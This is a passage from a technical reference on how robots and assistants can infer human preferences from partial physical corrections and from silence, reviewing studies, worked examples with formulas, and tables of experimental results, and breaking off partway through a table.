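Under-correction causes less lasting error than edge-stopping if the robot learns between corrections. Suppose the robot adopts the height where each correction ends. It starts the next trip at 24 cm, and the person moves the cup to 20.8 cm, then to 20.16 cm on the following trip, and the heights keep approaching 20 cm. Each push starts from a smaller error, so removing most of it takes less effort. With a step size of 1, the feature-difference update is slower, going to 32, 27.2 and then 24.3 cm, but it also approaches 20 cm. For the edge-stopper, the same update never got below 25 cm.

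This works only if the robot changes its behaviour between corrections. If every correction starts at 40 cm, they all end at 24 cm, no matter how many the robot collects.

The next table shows what happens when the learner allows for effort but gives it the wrong weight. The true weight is 0.25 throughout, and the robot starts each trip at the ideal it has just inferred. The last column adds a fixed penalty of 20 units for making any correction.

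| Effort weight the learner assumes | Inferred ideal after one correction | After two | After three | Where the cup settles with a fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 cm | 20.8 cm | 20.16 cm | 24 cm |
| 0.25 | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 0.5 | 16 cm | 20.8 cm | 19.84 cm | 16 cm |
| 1 | 8 cm | 27.2 cm | 15.68 cm | 15.68 cm |

A learner that assumes too much effort overshoots, and the person then has to lift the cup. The errors still shrink as long as the assumed weight on effort is below 1.5. Above that, each guess is further from 20 cm than the one before. A learner that ignores effort never overshoots in this way, which is one point in favour of the simple update.

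The fixed cost changes the result because it stops the person from making small corrections. If the cup is a distance D from the ideal, the best correction lowers the person's combined cost from D² to kD²/(1 + k), a saving of D²/(1 + k). They step in only if this saving exceeds the fixed cost F, so they correct only when

D² > F(1 + k)

With F = 20 and k = 0.25, the right-hand side is 25, so the person ignores any error of up to 5 cm. Their first correction moves the cup from 40 to 24 cm, which is 4 cm from the ideal, so they don't make a second. The cup stays at 24 cm, and they incur 16 units of loss on every trip.

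With both costs present, a robot that starts farther from the ideal can end up closer to it. If the robot starts at 44 cm, the person moves the cup to 24.8 cm and leaves it there. If it starts at 46 cm, the first correction ends at 25.2 cm, just outside the range of error the person ignores, so they correct it again and the cup settles at about 21 cm.

### Pushes that change more than one thing

Carelessness is a separate problem. A person pushing down on a robot's hand to lower a cup may also accidentally tilt the cup, and the feature-difference update then changes the weight on tilt too.

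*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan, 2018) notes in its abstract that real users' corrections do not isolate what they mean to change. It proposes assuming that a person means to change only one feature at any moment, although they may turn to another a moment later. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, reproduces the abstract in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018).

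To find that feature, the learner would ideally work out how the robot's best path would change if each weight changed on its own, then choose the feature whose effect on the path best matches the push. This takes too long during a push, so the method updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Losey and colleagues scaled the features to be equally sensitive, because otherwise the choice of units would decide whether 5 cm of height counts as more than 10 degrees of tilt.

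This rule reduced the need for corrections in their simulation of a person who kept pulling the cup towards their own body. They then tested it with twelve people and a seven-jointed robot arm, in an article that incorporates parts of the 2018 paper. The robot had a weight for each of three features: path length, the cup's height above the table and the cup's orientation. In one task only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other the weight on orientation was wrong too. Every participant did both tasks with a robot that updated all the weights at once and with one that updated a single weight at a time.

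| | Only height wrong | Height and orientation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | no significant difference | one at a time better |
| Height of the learned path | one at a time worse | one at a time better |
| Orientation in the learned path | one at a time better | one at a time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer with one at a time | fewer with one at a time |

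The rule thus protected the feature that was already right, but in the simpler task it made the robot worse at learning the feature that was wrong. Losey and colleagues called this result surprising. It may have happened because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the learner attributed those pushes entirely to orientation and learned nothing about height from them.

Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot was better at learning what they meant and less likely to make them undo what it had learned. However, they pushed both robots for about as long and with about as much force, and the robots did not differ overall in how well they carried out the task during the trial. Losey and colleagues had also told participants which rule each robot used, though not how to teach it, so some may have adjusted their pushes or ratings.

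Effort and carelessness can also combine. The under-correcting person's first three pushes lower the cup by 16, 3.2 and 0.64 cm. Suppose that each push also tilts the cup by an amount that the feature scaling treats as equal to 2 cm of height. The one-at-a-time rule then attributes the first two pushes to height and the third to tilt. The rule becomes less reliable as the robot gets closer to what the person wants, because the pushes get smaller. It also doesn't fix under-correction in the feature it selects, because it still learns from a push that ended too soon.

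### Ignoring how far the person pushed

If the length of a push is unreliable, the learner can use only its direction, as Jin and others proposed in 2022. A downward push from 40 cm then shows only that the ideal is below 40 cm. This holds whether the person stopped because pushing took effort, the arm was stiff or the cup's position was good enough.

The drawback is that the learner gets much less information from each correction. Suppose the cup has to clear an object 5 cm tall, so the ideal lies between 5 and 40 cm, and the robot always tries the middle of the remaining range. It tries 22.5 cm and the person pushes down, then 13.75 cm and the person pushes up, then about 18.1 cm and the person pushes up again. After four corrections, counting the one from 40 cm, the learner knows that the ideal is between 18.1 and 22.5 cm. But the person has to be willing to correct errors of 2 cm. Someone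 with the fixed cost above would not correct the robot at 22.5 cm, and the search would stall there.

A careless push can also get the direction wrong. Suppose the person cares far more about tilt than about height, and pushes down so clumsily that the tilt outweighs the improvement in height. Under the person's true weights, the push is then in the wrong direction overall. A learner that treats each direction as a strict constraint rules out those weights, and no later correction can restore them. A probabilistic learner would recover, but it needs an estimate of how often people push the wrong way.

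Recent work keeps somewhat more of the correction. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume only that the corrected behaviour is better than the behaviour it replaced. They allow for the possibility that the person made an acceptable recovery and would have liked something better still. Their method learns a value function V, which scores the robot's behaviour, and models the probability that a person prefers a to b as

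Θ((V(a) − V(b)) / σ)

where Θ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in people's preferences. The probability is one half when the two values are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. This is the cautious reading from the start of this reference, with a different curve in place of the Boltzmann model's.

They applied it to 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. One version compared the average value of the corrected path with that of the robot's planned path. Another stretched or compressed both paths to 30 points and required each corrected point to be better than the planned point at the same stage. They then scored how well each version inferred where the robot was meant to go, with zero meaning perfect agreement with a target centred on the true goal. With a neural network as the value function, the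 whole-path version scored 0.703 and the point-by-point version 0.073.

This is good evidence that real corrections contain usable comparisons, and that it helps to know where along a path the improvement occurred. It is weaker evidence that the method copes with under-correction. Training used the true goals, so a network could in principle learn to compensate if people regularly stopped short of them, but a robot in someone's home would not know the true goals. Wang and Fitzgerald also leave using the learned values to control a robot for future work.

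The under-correcting person moves the cup from 40 cm to 24, then to 20.8, then to 20.16. These moves show that the ideal height is at most 32 cm, then 22.4, then 20.48. The upper limits are all correct and soon become quite tight. But a value function that simply prefers lower cups also fits all three comparisons and would put the cup on the table, as a straight-line score would in Expert Intervention Learning.

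### Extending a correction to the rest of the path

A push can also be partial because the person touched only one stretch of the path. The bending rule from Losey and colleagues spreads such a push along the rest of the path. In their experiments, the matrix A penalised differences in velocity, so if a path runs level at 40 cm and the person pushes its midpoint down to 24 cm, the path bends into a shallow V between its two fixed ends. The midpoint drops 16 cm, but points halfway between it and either end drop only 8 cm. The average height of the bent path is 32 cm, even though the person may have wanted the whole path low.

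Wang and Fitzgerald describe a different method, proposed by Zhang and Dragan in 2019, that treats a local correction as part of a demonstration and generalizes from it to the whole path the person intended. If the person wanted the cup at the same height throughout, one push would ideally be enough to lower the entire path.

This assumes that the person's reason for pushing at one point applies elsewhere too. Someone who lowers the cup only where it passes over a hard floor may not care about its height over a carpet, and a learner without a feature for the type of floor would extend the correction to both. If the person stopped short at 24 cm because pushing further took too much effort, a learner that extends the correction accurately will keep the cup at 24 cm all the way. Wang and Fitzgerald reject inferring the behaviour the person wants overall from a local correction, for much the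 same reason that they reject treating corrections as optimal.

Still, some generalization is useful. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a robot arm to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. One robot only bent its path after each push, while another used the bent path to update its reward and then replanned. The second robot followed the desired path by itself after four corrections, while the first needed more corrections and more effort from the person. But the simulated person waited until the robot's error passed a threshold and then guided it all the way back to the desired path, so the comparison shows the benefit of generalizing from complete corrections but does not test partial ones.

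### Reading several pushes together

People often make several pushes because one can't fix everything. Li and colleagues studied an example with two robot arms and a grocery bag. A learner that interprets the first push on its own wrongly infers that the person doesn't mind if the bag is squashed.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence. For K pushes, they define the accumulated evidence for a set of weights θ as

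D = Σ δ^(K−t) R(ξ_t; θ) − γ Σ ‖a_t‖²

Here ξ_t is the path after push t, a_t is the push, δ makes earlier paths count for less, and γ is the weight on effort. The reward of the intermediate paths matters because, under this model, people avoid passing through very bad behaviour on the way to good behaviour. The effort term counts against reward weights under which some of the pushes would have been unnecessary.

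The learner then compares D with the highest value that any sequence of K pushes could have reached under the same weights. Finding this maximum is slow because it requires choosing both when to push and how hard. Li and colleagues therefore compute it beforehand for a set of candidate weights and store the results, so only a quick calculation remains while the person is pushing.

In a test of this, nine people physically corrected two real robot arms carrying a bag, in five episodes each. The robot had to pick the right reward from three candidates.

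| Reading of the pushes | Correct reward identified |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82 per cent |
| Only the final path | 53 per cent |
| Each push independently | 31 per cent |

Guessing would succeed a third of the time, so treating the pushes as independent was no better than chance. In a browser-based task with fifteen people, learning from the final path worked about as well as learning from the sequence when people steered one robot, but much worse when they steered two. The sequence's advantage therefore depends on the parts of the task being linked, so that fixing one disturbs another. Li and colleagues also told participants which reward to teach and asked them to correct the robot as well as possible with little effort. In addition, a three-way choice between quite different rewards can't reveal an error of a few centimetres.

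The method does keep the effort term that the feature-difference update loses, because the highest possible D depends on both θ and γ. For a single push on the cup, it reduces to the earlier formula for the inferred ideal, with γ as the assumed effort weight. It therefore accounts correctly for under-correction only if the designer has chosen the right γ.

The learner must also count the pushes correctly. Suppose the person lowers the cup to 24 cm and then, in the same task, to 20.8 cm. A learner that assumes the right effort weight but sees only the final height treats this as one long, tiring push and infers an ideal of 16 cm. Li and colleagues' formula, with both paths given equal weight, gives about 20.4 cm. It is slightly off because it assumes the person planned the two pushes together, when this person decided on them one at a time. Reading each push separately, with the right effort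 weight, would give exactly 20 cm. A sequence model therefore has no advantage over a good model of each push for a single cup, but its extra complexity is justified in tasks like carrying the bag.

### Learning less from pushes that fit badly

Bobu and colleagues start from the possibility that the person is correcting something the robot has no feature for. For example, a person may twist a robot's hand to keep a mug upright when the robot's only feature is distance to the table. If the twist also moves the hand towards the table, the feature-difference update treats it as evidence about how far from the table the person wants the hand to be.

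Their method estimates how well the robot's features explain each push and scales the update accordingly. It finds the smallest push u* that would have produced the same change in features and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = n / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where n is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the effort penalty. As an illustration, take two directions and set λ to 1. If someone pushes down with a force of 4 units and sideways with 3, and a straight push of 4 units would have lowered the cup just as much, the estimate is 2/(2 × 9), or about 0.11. With only 1 unit of sideways force it rises to 1. For a perfectly straight push it has no upper limit.

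To turn β̂ into a probability that the robot's features explain a push, Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew whether the robot had the feature relevant to each one. The learner multiplies the ordinary update by this probability, so the weights hardly change when it is near zero. In their mug example, the robot learned a false preference about the table with the ordinary update, and its arm's motion oscillated. The scaled update left the weight almost unchanged.

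They make this estimate separately for each feature, because people tend to change several by accident. A downward push that slightly tilts the cup is an efficient way to lower it but an inefficient way to tilt it, so the weight on tilt should change less. This is similar to the one-at-a-time rule, but it can update several features by different amounts instead of having to choose one.

But the method can't detect under-correction. It compares each push with the smallest push that would have achieved the same result, which may be much less than the person wanted. A straight push of 2 units that stops halfway is as efficient as a straight push of 4 units that goes all the way, so the learner treats both as fully reliable. It gives less weight to awkward pushes, so someone with an unsteady hand might move the cup to exactly the right height and still teach the robot very little. Bobu and colleagues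 also suggest that an assistive robot could ignore pushes it can't explain, which would make matters worse for such a person.

They also acknowledge that a push meant to correct something the robot has no feature for may still look efficient in terms of the features it does have, and that this will happen more often the more features it has. The robot would then need many varied corrections to show that no single set of weights could explain them all.

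Even when the robot recognizes that it can't explain a push, it still lacks the feature that would explain it. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the person teaches the robot this feature by moving the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, for instance from above a laptop to well clear of it. FERL trains a neural network to give values that decrease along each movement and are similar at the ends of all of them. This brings back the problem of effort, because the learner treats the end of each movement as a place where the feature no longer matters. If a person regularly lets go too early, the robot may learn to keep too small a distance from the laptop.

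*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses the ambiguity of physical corrections. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the edge of the table, and any of these could be the reason for the drag. In their system, the person can instead move virtual objects in an extended-reality copy of the scene, without changing the robot's motion. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must be what they care about.

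They tested this in a scene where a cup that the robot could safely ignore stood next to the laptop. When the robot arm moved during training, none of their models linked the cost to the laptop rather than to the area around both objects. When the laptop moved instead, one of the new models learned something close to the correct cost. This model described each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the object was equivalent to moving the hand the other way. Two models that had to learn such relations assigned the cost to too wide an area, and FERL failed to link the cost to the laptop at all.

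Ngui and colleagues produced all the training movements themselves, so their results show what careful edits can teach. They plan to study how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. They also want to use edits that stop at the boundary of what is acceptable to estimate how much each feature matters. Stopping at the boundary would then provide useful data instead of causing errors, provided that people stop because they have reached the boundary and not because they are tired.

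## Silence that does not mean approval

Silence can mean that the behaviour is within the person's tolerance, but it can also have causes that have little to do with how good the behaviour is. A person who does nothing may not have looked at the cup, whereas someone who stops pushing at 24 or 25 cm has at least looked at it and reacted.

### Eight causes of silence

In each of these examples, the robot carries the cup at 40 cm, the person would like it at 20 cm, and they do nothing:

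- They aren't watching, because they have gone to answer the door.
- They are watching but don't notice, because the height is hard to judge from their chair.
- They notice too late, and the robot has put the cup down before they can reach the arm.
- They expect the robot to recover, and assume it will lower the cup once it has passed the lamp.
- They doubt their own judgement, and think the robot may have a reason to carry the cup so high.
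- They can't give the right correction, because they don't know how to push the arm down without tilting the cup.
- They don't find it worth the trouble, because the trip will be over in three seconds.
- They have given up on the robot, which went back to 40 cm after each of their last five pushes.

People correct an agent late when they are slow to notice a problem or wait to see whether the agent recovers. For real interventions, *Q-OIL* (2026) compares the value of the agent's action at each moment with the value of the best action available. The ratio was nearly the same when people stepped in as when they didn't. Progress over the preceding steps separated the two cases better, and in the three runs plotted, people took over after the agent had stalled or regressed. An action that nobody interrupts may therefore be as bad as one that somebody does, and silence shortly before a takeover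 is poor evidence of approval. Expert Intervention Learning already allows for this delay.

Doubt and giving up depend on what people believe about the robot. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a significant gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. A teacher may stop pushing the robot because they wrongly think their last push had no effect, or because they wrongly think it worked and are waiting for an improvement that never comes.

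Most learning methods don't distinguish between these causes. Some use the stretches where an expert doesn't intervene, either by constraining the scores of the robot's actions there or by giving those actions a fixed weight when copying them. But according to *MILE* (2025), none of these earlier methods models why the expert chose not to step in.

### How much one silence proves

The exact test compares how often the person is silent after good behaviour with how often they are silent after bad behaviour:

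odds of good after a silence = odds of good before it × P(silence | good) / P(silence | bad)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Silence is evidence for "good" if the ratio is above 1, evidence for "bad" if it is below 1, and uninformative if it is exactly 1, as when the person has left the room.

Suppose someone never corrects good behaviour and corrects bad behaviour half the time, so silence is twice as likely after good behaviour as after bad. If the robot behaves well on nine steps out of ten, the odds that a step is good start at 9 to 1, and silence raises them to 18 to 1. If it behaves well on only one step in five, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 1 to 2. The behaviour is then still probably bad, even though the silence counted in its favour.

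How often a person is silent does not determine the ratio. If a robot errs on one step in twenty and the person corrects every error, they are silent 95 per cent of the time, and each silence means the step was correct. If it errs on every second step and the person corrects a tenth of the errors, they are also silent 95 per cent of the time, but the ratio is only about 1.1.

Uncommon causes of silence also add up. If each of the eight causes keeps the person silent one time in ten when none of the others has already done so, the person corrects 0.9⁸ of the bad behaviour, or 43 per cent. They let the other 57 per cent pass, so the ratio is about 1.8.

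The test also depends on which behaviours the learner compares. A person losing patience might correct 60 per cent of near misses, which need only a small push, and 10 per cent of hopeless attempts. Silence is then 2.25 times as likely after a hopeless attempt as after a near miss, so a learner that treats silence as praise will prefer the hopeless behaviour.

### Many silences with one cause

After a long silence, a learner may multiply the likelihood ratios for all the steps. Suppose the cup stays at the same height for ten steps, and an attentive person has a 50% chance of missing a bad height at each step. The chance of missing it all ten times is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If the person never corrects a good height, a learner that assumes they were attentive multiplies the odds that the height is good by 1,024.

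Now suppose there is a probability of 0.1 that the person was absent throughout. The chance of ten silent steps with a bad height becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

and the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the first term stays at 0.1 however many silent steps follow, so the ratio can never exceed 10. Ten silent steps are worth only slightly more here than three silent steps from someone who is certainly attentive, which give 8 to 1.

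The problem comes from the silent steps sharing a cause, not from how often the person is absent. If the person were absent a tenth of the time, but independently at each step, they would miss a bad height with probability 0.55 per step. Ten silent steps would then give a ratio of about 395 to 1.

The difference matters most for an unreliable robot. If the odds start at 9 to 1 against the height, a learner that assumes attention ends up at about 114 to 1 in favour of it, while one that allows for absence ends up at roughly even odds. The same allowance would have restrained the learner in the first section, which multiplied its odds by 55 for each of ten silent moments. If it had assigned a 0.1 probability to the person being absent throughout, the ten moments together would have multiplied its odds by about 8.5.

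Other behaviour can show that the person was there. If they straightened the cup during the ten steps, that would rule out their being absent the whole time, and their silence about the height would be much stronger evidence of approval. But other causes of silence can also last for all ten steps. A person who can't judge height from their chair, or doesn't know how to lower the arm without spilling, will correct the tilt but never the height. If the probability of such a cause is 0.1, the ratio falls back to about 10.

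### Teachers who praise and teachers who criticise

In the absence example, silence is at worst weak evidence of approval, but some teachers use silence as criticism. Many dog trainers give a treat when the dog does the right thing and do nothing when it does the wrong thing, so the dog learns from a missing treat that it made a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, silence means the dog did the right thing.

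Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model of these teaching styles. After each action, the teacher decides whether it was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If they think it was right, they praise it with probability 1 − μ⁺ and otherwise stay silent. If they think it was wrong, they criticise it with probability 1 − μ⁻ and otherwise stay silent. The likelihood ratio for silence is then

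((1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻) / (εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻)

The two values of μ describe the style. In one of their simulations, Loftin and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and each μ to either 0.1 or 0.9, which gives the following ratios:

| Style | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action | Effect of one silence on the odds that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on both | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | none |
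| Mostly praises | 14 per cent | 86 per cent | divides them by 6.1 |
| Mostly criticises | 86 per cent | 14 per cent | multiplies them by 6.1 |

If a person can only correct a robot, their silence usually suggests approval. If they can also praise it, the robot has to learn how they use praise and correction before it can interpret their silence.

To see which styles people adopt, Loftin and colleagues had them train an animated dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the screen, the dog ran towards one of the four edges, and the person could reward it, punish it or do nothing. In the first two studies, 105 people completed at least one training session. The researchers classified each session by whether the person gave feedback on more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. A later set of studies recruited paid workers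 online and replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow in some sessions.

| Style | Sessions with volunteers | Sessions with paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on both | 93 | 446 |
| Mostly praised | 125 | 59 |
| Mostly criticised | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely commented | 3 | 10 |

The groups differed partly because some volunteers came from dog-training forums, where training by reward is common. Among the paid workers, the distribution of styles didn't differ significantly between the dog and the robot. The figures for paid workers exclude sessions in which the agent learned less than half the task, which may have removed some of the quietest teachers.

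Silence is a sign of approval only from people who mostly criticise, and hardly anyone in either group did. So when people can both praise and criticise, interpreting silence as approval is right for very few of them. Most of the paid workers commented so consistently that their silence carried little information, and more than half of the volunteers' sessions fitted the style in which silence means disapproval.

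A person's style can also change. In the first study, 85 per cent of sessions kept one style throughout, but ten of the 64 that began with mostly praise ended with comments on both right and wrong actions. In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues noted that this change often coincided with better performance by the dog, and suggested that people might have been trying to preserve behaviour it had already learned. One participant described ignoring wrong actions throughout, while praising every right action at first and only some of them later, so this person's silence was a criticism at first but gradually came to mean very little.

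### Learning what a teacher's silence means

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced two learning methods based on this model, SABL and I-SABL. SABL needs the designer to supply the teacher's style in advance, and it applies Bayes' rule after each action, including actions that the teacher met with silence. I-SABL infers the style while it learns.

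It can do this because explicit comments soon reveal the right action in some situations. In those situations, I-SABL can see whether the teacher's silences tend to follow right or wrong actions, and it uses the answer to interpret silence elsewhere. For each situation it chooses the action with the highest value of

α × (praises − criticisms) + β × silences

where all three numbers count the responses that this action has received in this situation. The weight β is positive if silence seems to follow right actions and negative if it seems to follow wrong ones. Since the estimate of the style depends on which actions are right, and the other way round, I-SABL alternates between the two until its choices stop changing.

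The first user study compared SABL with two methods that treat praise as +1 and criticism as −1. One of them ignored silence and the other counted it as zero, making it better than criticism but worse than praise. SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, against 17 and 19 per cent for the other two. SABL assumed that teachers comment equally often on right and wrong actions, so it ignored silence too, and its advantage must have come from how it used explicit comments.

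The second study, which is the more important test, compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL, mostly using participants who had experience training dogs. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. The two were about equally fast until the dog was three-quarters correct, after which I-SABL was faster. Loftin and colleagues expected this pattern, because I-SABL needs some explicit comments before it can infer a trainer's style.

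A simulation shows what a wrong assumption costs. The learner had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours a simulated teacher wanted on a 15-by-15 grid. The numbers are the average steps it took:

| How the learner interprets silence | Teacher who mostly praises | Teacher who mostly criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the style (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |
| As no evidence | 153 | 191 |
| As a sign of a wrong action | 65 | failed in most runs |
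| As a sign of a right action | failed in most runs | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time, but the learner still succeeded. A learner that took silence to mean the opposite of what the teacher intended usually never did. So a learner that knows nothing about its teacher does better to ignore silence than to guess what it means. If it gets enough explicit comments, it does better still to infer the teacher's style from them. A learner that gets only corrections has much less evidence for this because it never receives praise.

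These simulated teachers followed the same model that the learner used, in which each silence is independent of the others given the teacher's style. The simulations therefore didn't include teachers who left the room. If a teacher who mostly praised did leave, a learner that had inferred this style would divide its odds in favour of a correct action by 6.1 each time the action went unpraised. Two such silences would turn odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the action into almost 2 to 1 against it.

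The user studies don't fill this gap, because they used only sessions that the participant ended by pressing a button. In the second study, 26 of the 43 people completed such a session. Anyone who got bored and wandered off left no usable session, but a robot in someone's home would have to interpret this kind of silence. The button press was also ambiguous, because Loftin and colleagues told participants to stop either when the dog had learned the task well enough or when they felt it would not learn any more.

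Mistakes are also harder to measure in silence than in comments. Loftin and colleagues estimated error rates of 8.5 per cent for the volunteers and 3.4 per cent for the paid workers, but only from cases where people praised or criticised. When someone didn't respond to a wrong action, the researchers couldn't tell from the records whether that person had misjudged it, missed it or chosen not to comment.

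### Treating silence as good or bad

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested several interpretations of silence on the same human data. Their 26 participants watched recordings of Pac-Man, a video game in which a character collects food in a maze and avoids a ghost. The character paused after each action so that participants could press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Participants were silent 30 per cent of the time on average, even though the pauses made it hard to respond too late.

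Each participant first judged two recordings without instructions about silence. Cederborg and colleagues then told half the participants that the character would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same recordings, so that the actions were equivalent but looked new. A learning program used each participant's comments while it practised for 1,000 games, and its average score measured how useful the comments were.

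| Source of the comments | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People given no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

The human comments were better than those of the simulated teacher, which had only one winning strategy and criticised other good moves. But in this experiment, people who were told that silence would count as approval gave less useful comments than they had without any instruction.

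Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the program interpreted silence. It learned best by treating silence as "good", even when the researchers had told people that silence would mean "bad". This seems to show that people naturally use silence to approve and that an instruction can't easily change the habit.

Cederborg and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on the agent's error rate. They made the recordings by playing the game themselves, so most of the actions were much better than random. When they marked every recorded action as good, without using any human comments, the program did significantly better than when they marked every action as bad. The program started by giving each action even odds of being good, which was too pessimistic for these recordings. It also assumed that a comment was right 70 per cent of the time, so each "good" multiplied the odds by 0.7/0.3,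 or about 2.3. Counting silences as "good" would therefore have improved the odds even if the participants had been silent at random.

The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and a robot that usually carried the cup at the wrong height might well have reversed the result. Cederborg and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment on tasks with different balances of good and bad actions. They also suggested that the best interpretation of silence might differ between people. One teacher's silence might mean that an action was acceptable but not ideal, another's might mean that it was a minor mistake, and a third's might mean nothing useful.

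### Users who leave without comment

Language assistants face the same problem when a user reads an answer and leaves. The user may have got what they needed, or they may have given up. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a system that trains a small language model each night on the attempts that a separate model, the judge, labels successful based on users' reactions. The judge treats silence, settling for a poor result and leaving without a word as no evidence, so the assistant learns nothing from them. A revised judge, which first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict, mistook 1.0 per cent of polite give-ups and complaints for success, down from 15.8 per cent. It also missed more real approval, and the assistant had only about two examples a day to learn from.

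Even a clear verdict can mislead when the user doesn't know what happened. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their request, 80 per cent of the attempts the assistant learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the percentages may not hold for real people.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that complaints were frequent in later messages while praise was rare. A satisfied user is therefore likely to say nothing, much like one who has given up. This kind of labelling also can't show what users thought of the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it. Even praise didn't always mean an answer was good, since some users praised an assistant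 for going along with harmful requests. When Liu and colleagues trained models to favour answers that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints, the results were mixed. One model, trained on one of their two collections of conversations, scored the same as before on a set of short questions but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder set.

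## What people were measured doing when they could correct a robot

How much can be inferred from a person's silence depends on how often they let mistakes pass and how often they correct a robot that was doing fine. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* measured both. Sixty people each watched a robot arm try to place 64 coloured shapes in holes of the matching colour, and could take hold of the arm and steer it at any time. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 25 per cent of trials for half of the participants and in 75 per cent for the other half. When it was going to fail, it headed equally often for a hole of the wrong colour and for a spot near the right hole.

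The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact the robot learned nothing and everyone received the full bonus. Because the researchers had planned every path in advance, they knew how each trial would have ended without help and could count two kinds of mistake:

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
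| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0 per cent | 9.8 per cent |

The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases. They expected people to trust the good robot too much and miss its failures, and to distrust the poor robot and correct it needlessly.

### Earlier corrections for the better robot

The timing also went against their predictions. When the robot took the shortest path, people first took hold of the good robot after 13.5 seconds on average, with 14 per cent of the path left, and the poor one after 14.3 seconds, with 5 per cent left. When the robot exaggerated its movements to make its target obvious, the averages were 13.6 seconds for the good robot, with 16 per cent left, and 14.8 seconds for the poor one, with 4 per cent left. The researchers reported no such difference for a third style of motion, in which the robot first headed towards holes that were not its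 target. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used data from 120 participants in the same task and found that many waited until the robot had almost finished before correcting it.

The researchers suggest that expectations explain the results. In their account, people expect a lot of a robot that usually succeeds, so they step in at the first hint of a problem, but they give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after their hypotheses had failed, and the study did not test it.

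They also estimated where the robot seemed to be heading when the person stepped in, and measured the gap between that and the correct target. For the first two styles of motion, the gap was smaller with the good robot, which they took as a sign that people were less tolerant of its errors. But the comparison includes needless corrections. Based on the figures in the table, roughly a quarter of the corrections of the good robot came in trials that were going to succeed, against fewer than one in a hundred for the poor robot. In those trials the robot was heading for the right hole, so the gap would tend to be small however tolerant the person was. Comparing only the trials that were going to fail would be a better test.

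Participants missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second. They may have needed some practice to recognise a failure in time. If boredom or giving up had caused most of the silence, misses should have become more common as the session went on.

### An inconsistency in the figures for silence

A learner's data show only whether the person stepped in, not which trials were going to fail, so it needs an estimate of the share of uncorrected trials that were failures. The paper puts this share at 4.1 per cent for the poor robot and 7.1 per cent for the good one. The researchers conclude that silence is a less reliable endorsement when the robot is highly competent.

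These shares don't match the ones this reference calculated from the paper's other figures. In 100 trials with the poor robot, 75 are heading for failure, and people leave 11.3 per cent of those uncorrected, or about 8.5. They also leave 98 per cent of the 25 successes uncorrected, or about 24.5. So about 8.5 of the 33 uncorrected trials are failures, which is 26 per cent. The same calculation for the good robot gives 1 per cent.

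The paper averages the share over participants instead of pooling their trials, but that can't explain the difference for the poor robot. Each person who supervised it saw 48 failures and 16 successes. The average share would be lowest, at about 8.5 per cent, if all the misses came from a few people who never corrected anything.

The number of corrections points to a possible explanation. The paper's analysis of effort includes more corrections of the poor robot than its miss rate allows. If the two miss rates belong to the opposite robots, most of the figures fit much better:

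| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of uncorrected trials that were failures** | | |
| As printed | 4.1 per cent | 7.1 per cent |
| Calculated from the printed miss rates | 25.7 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| Calculated with the miss rates exchanged | 7.9 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| **Number of first corrections** | | |
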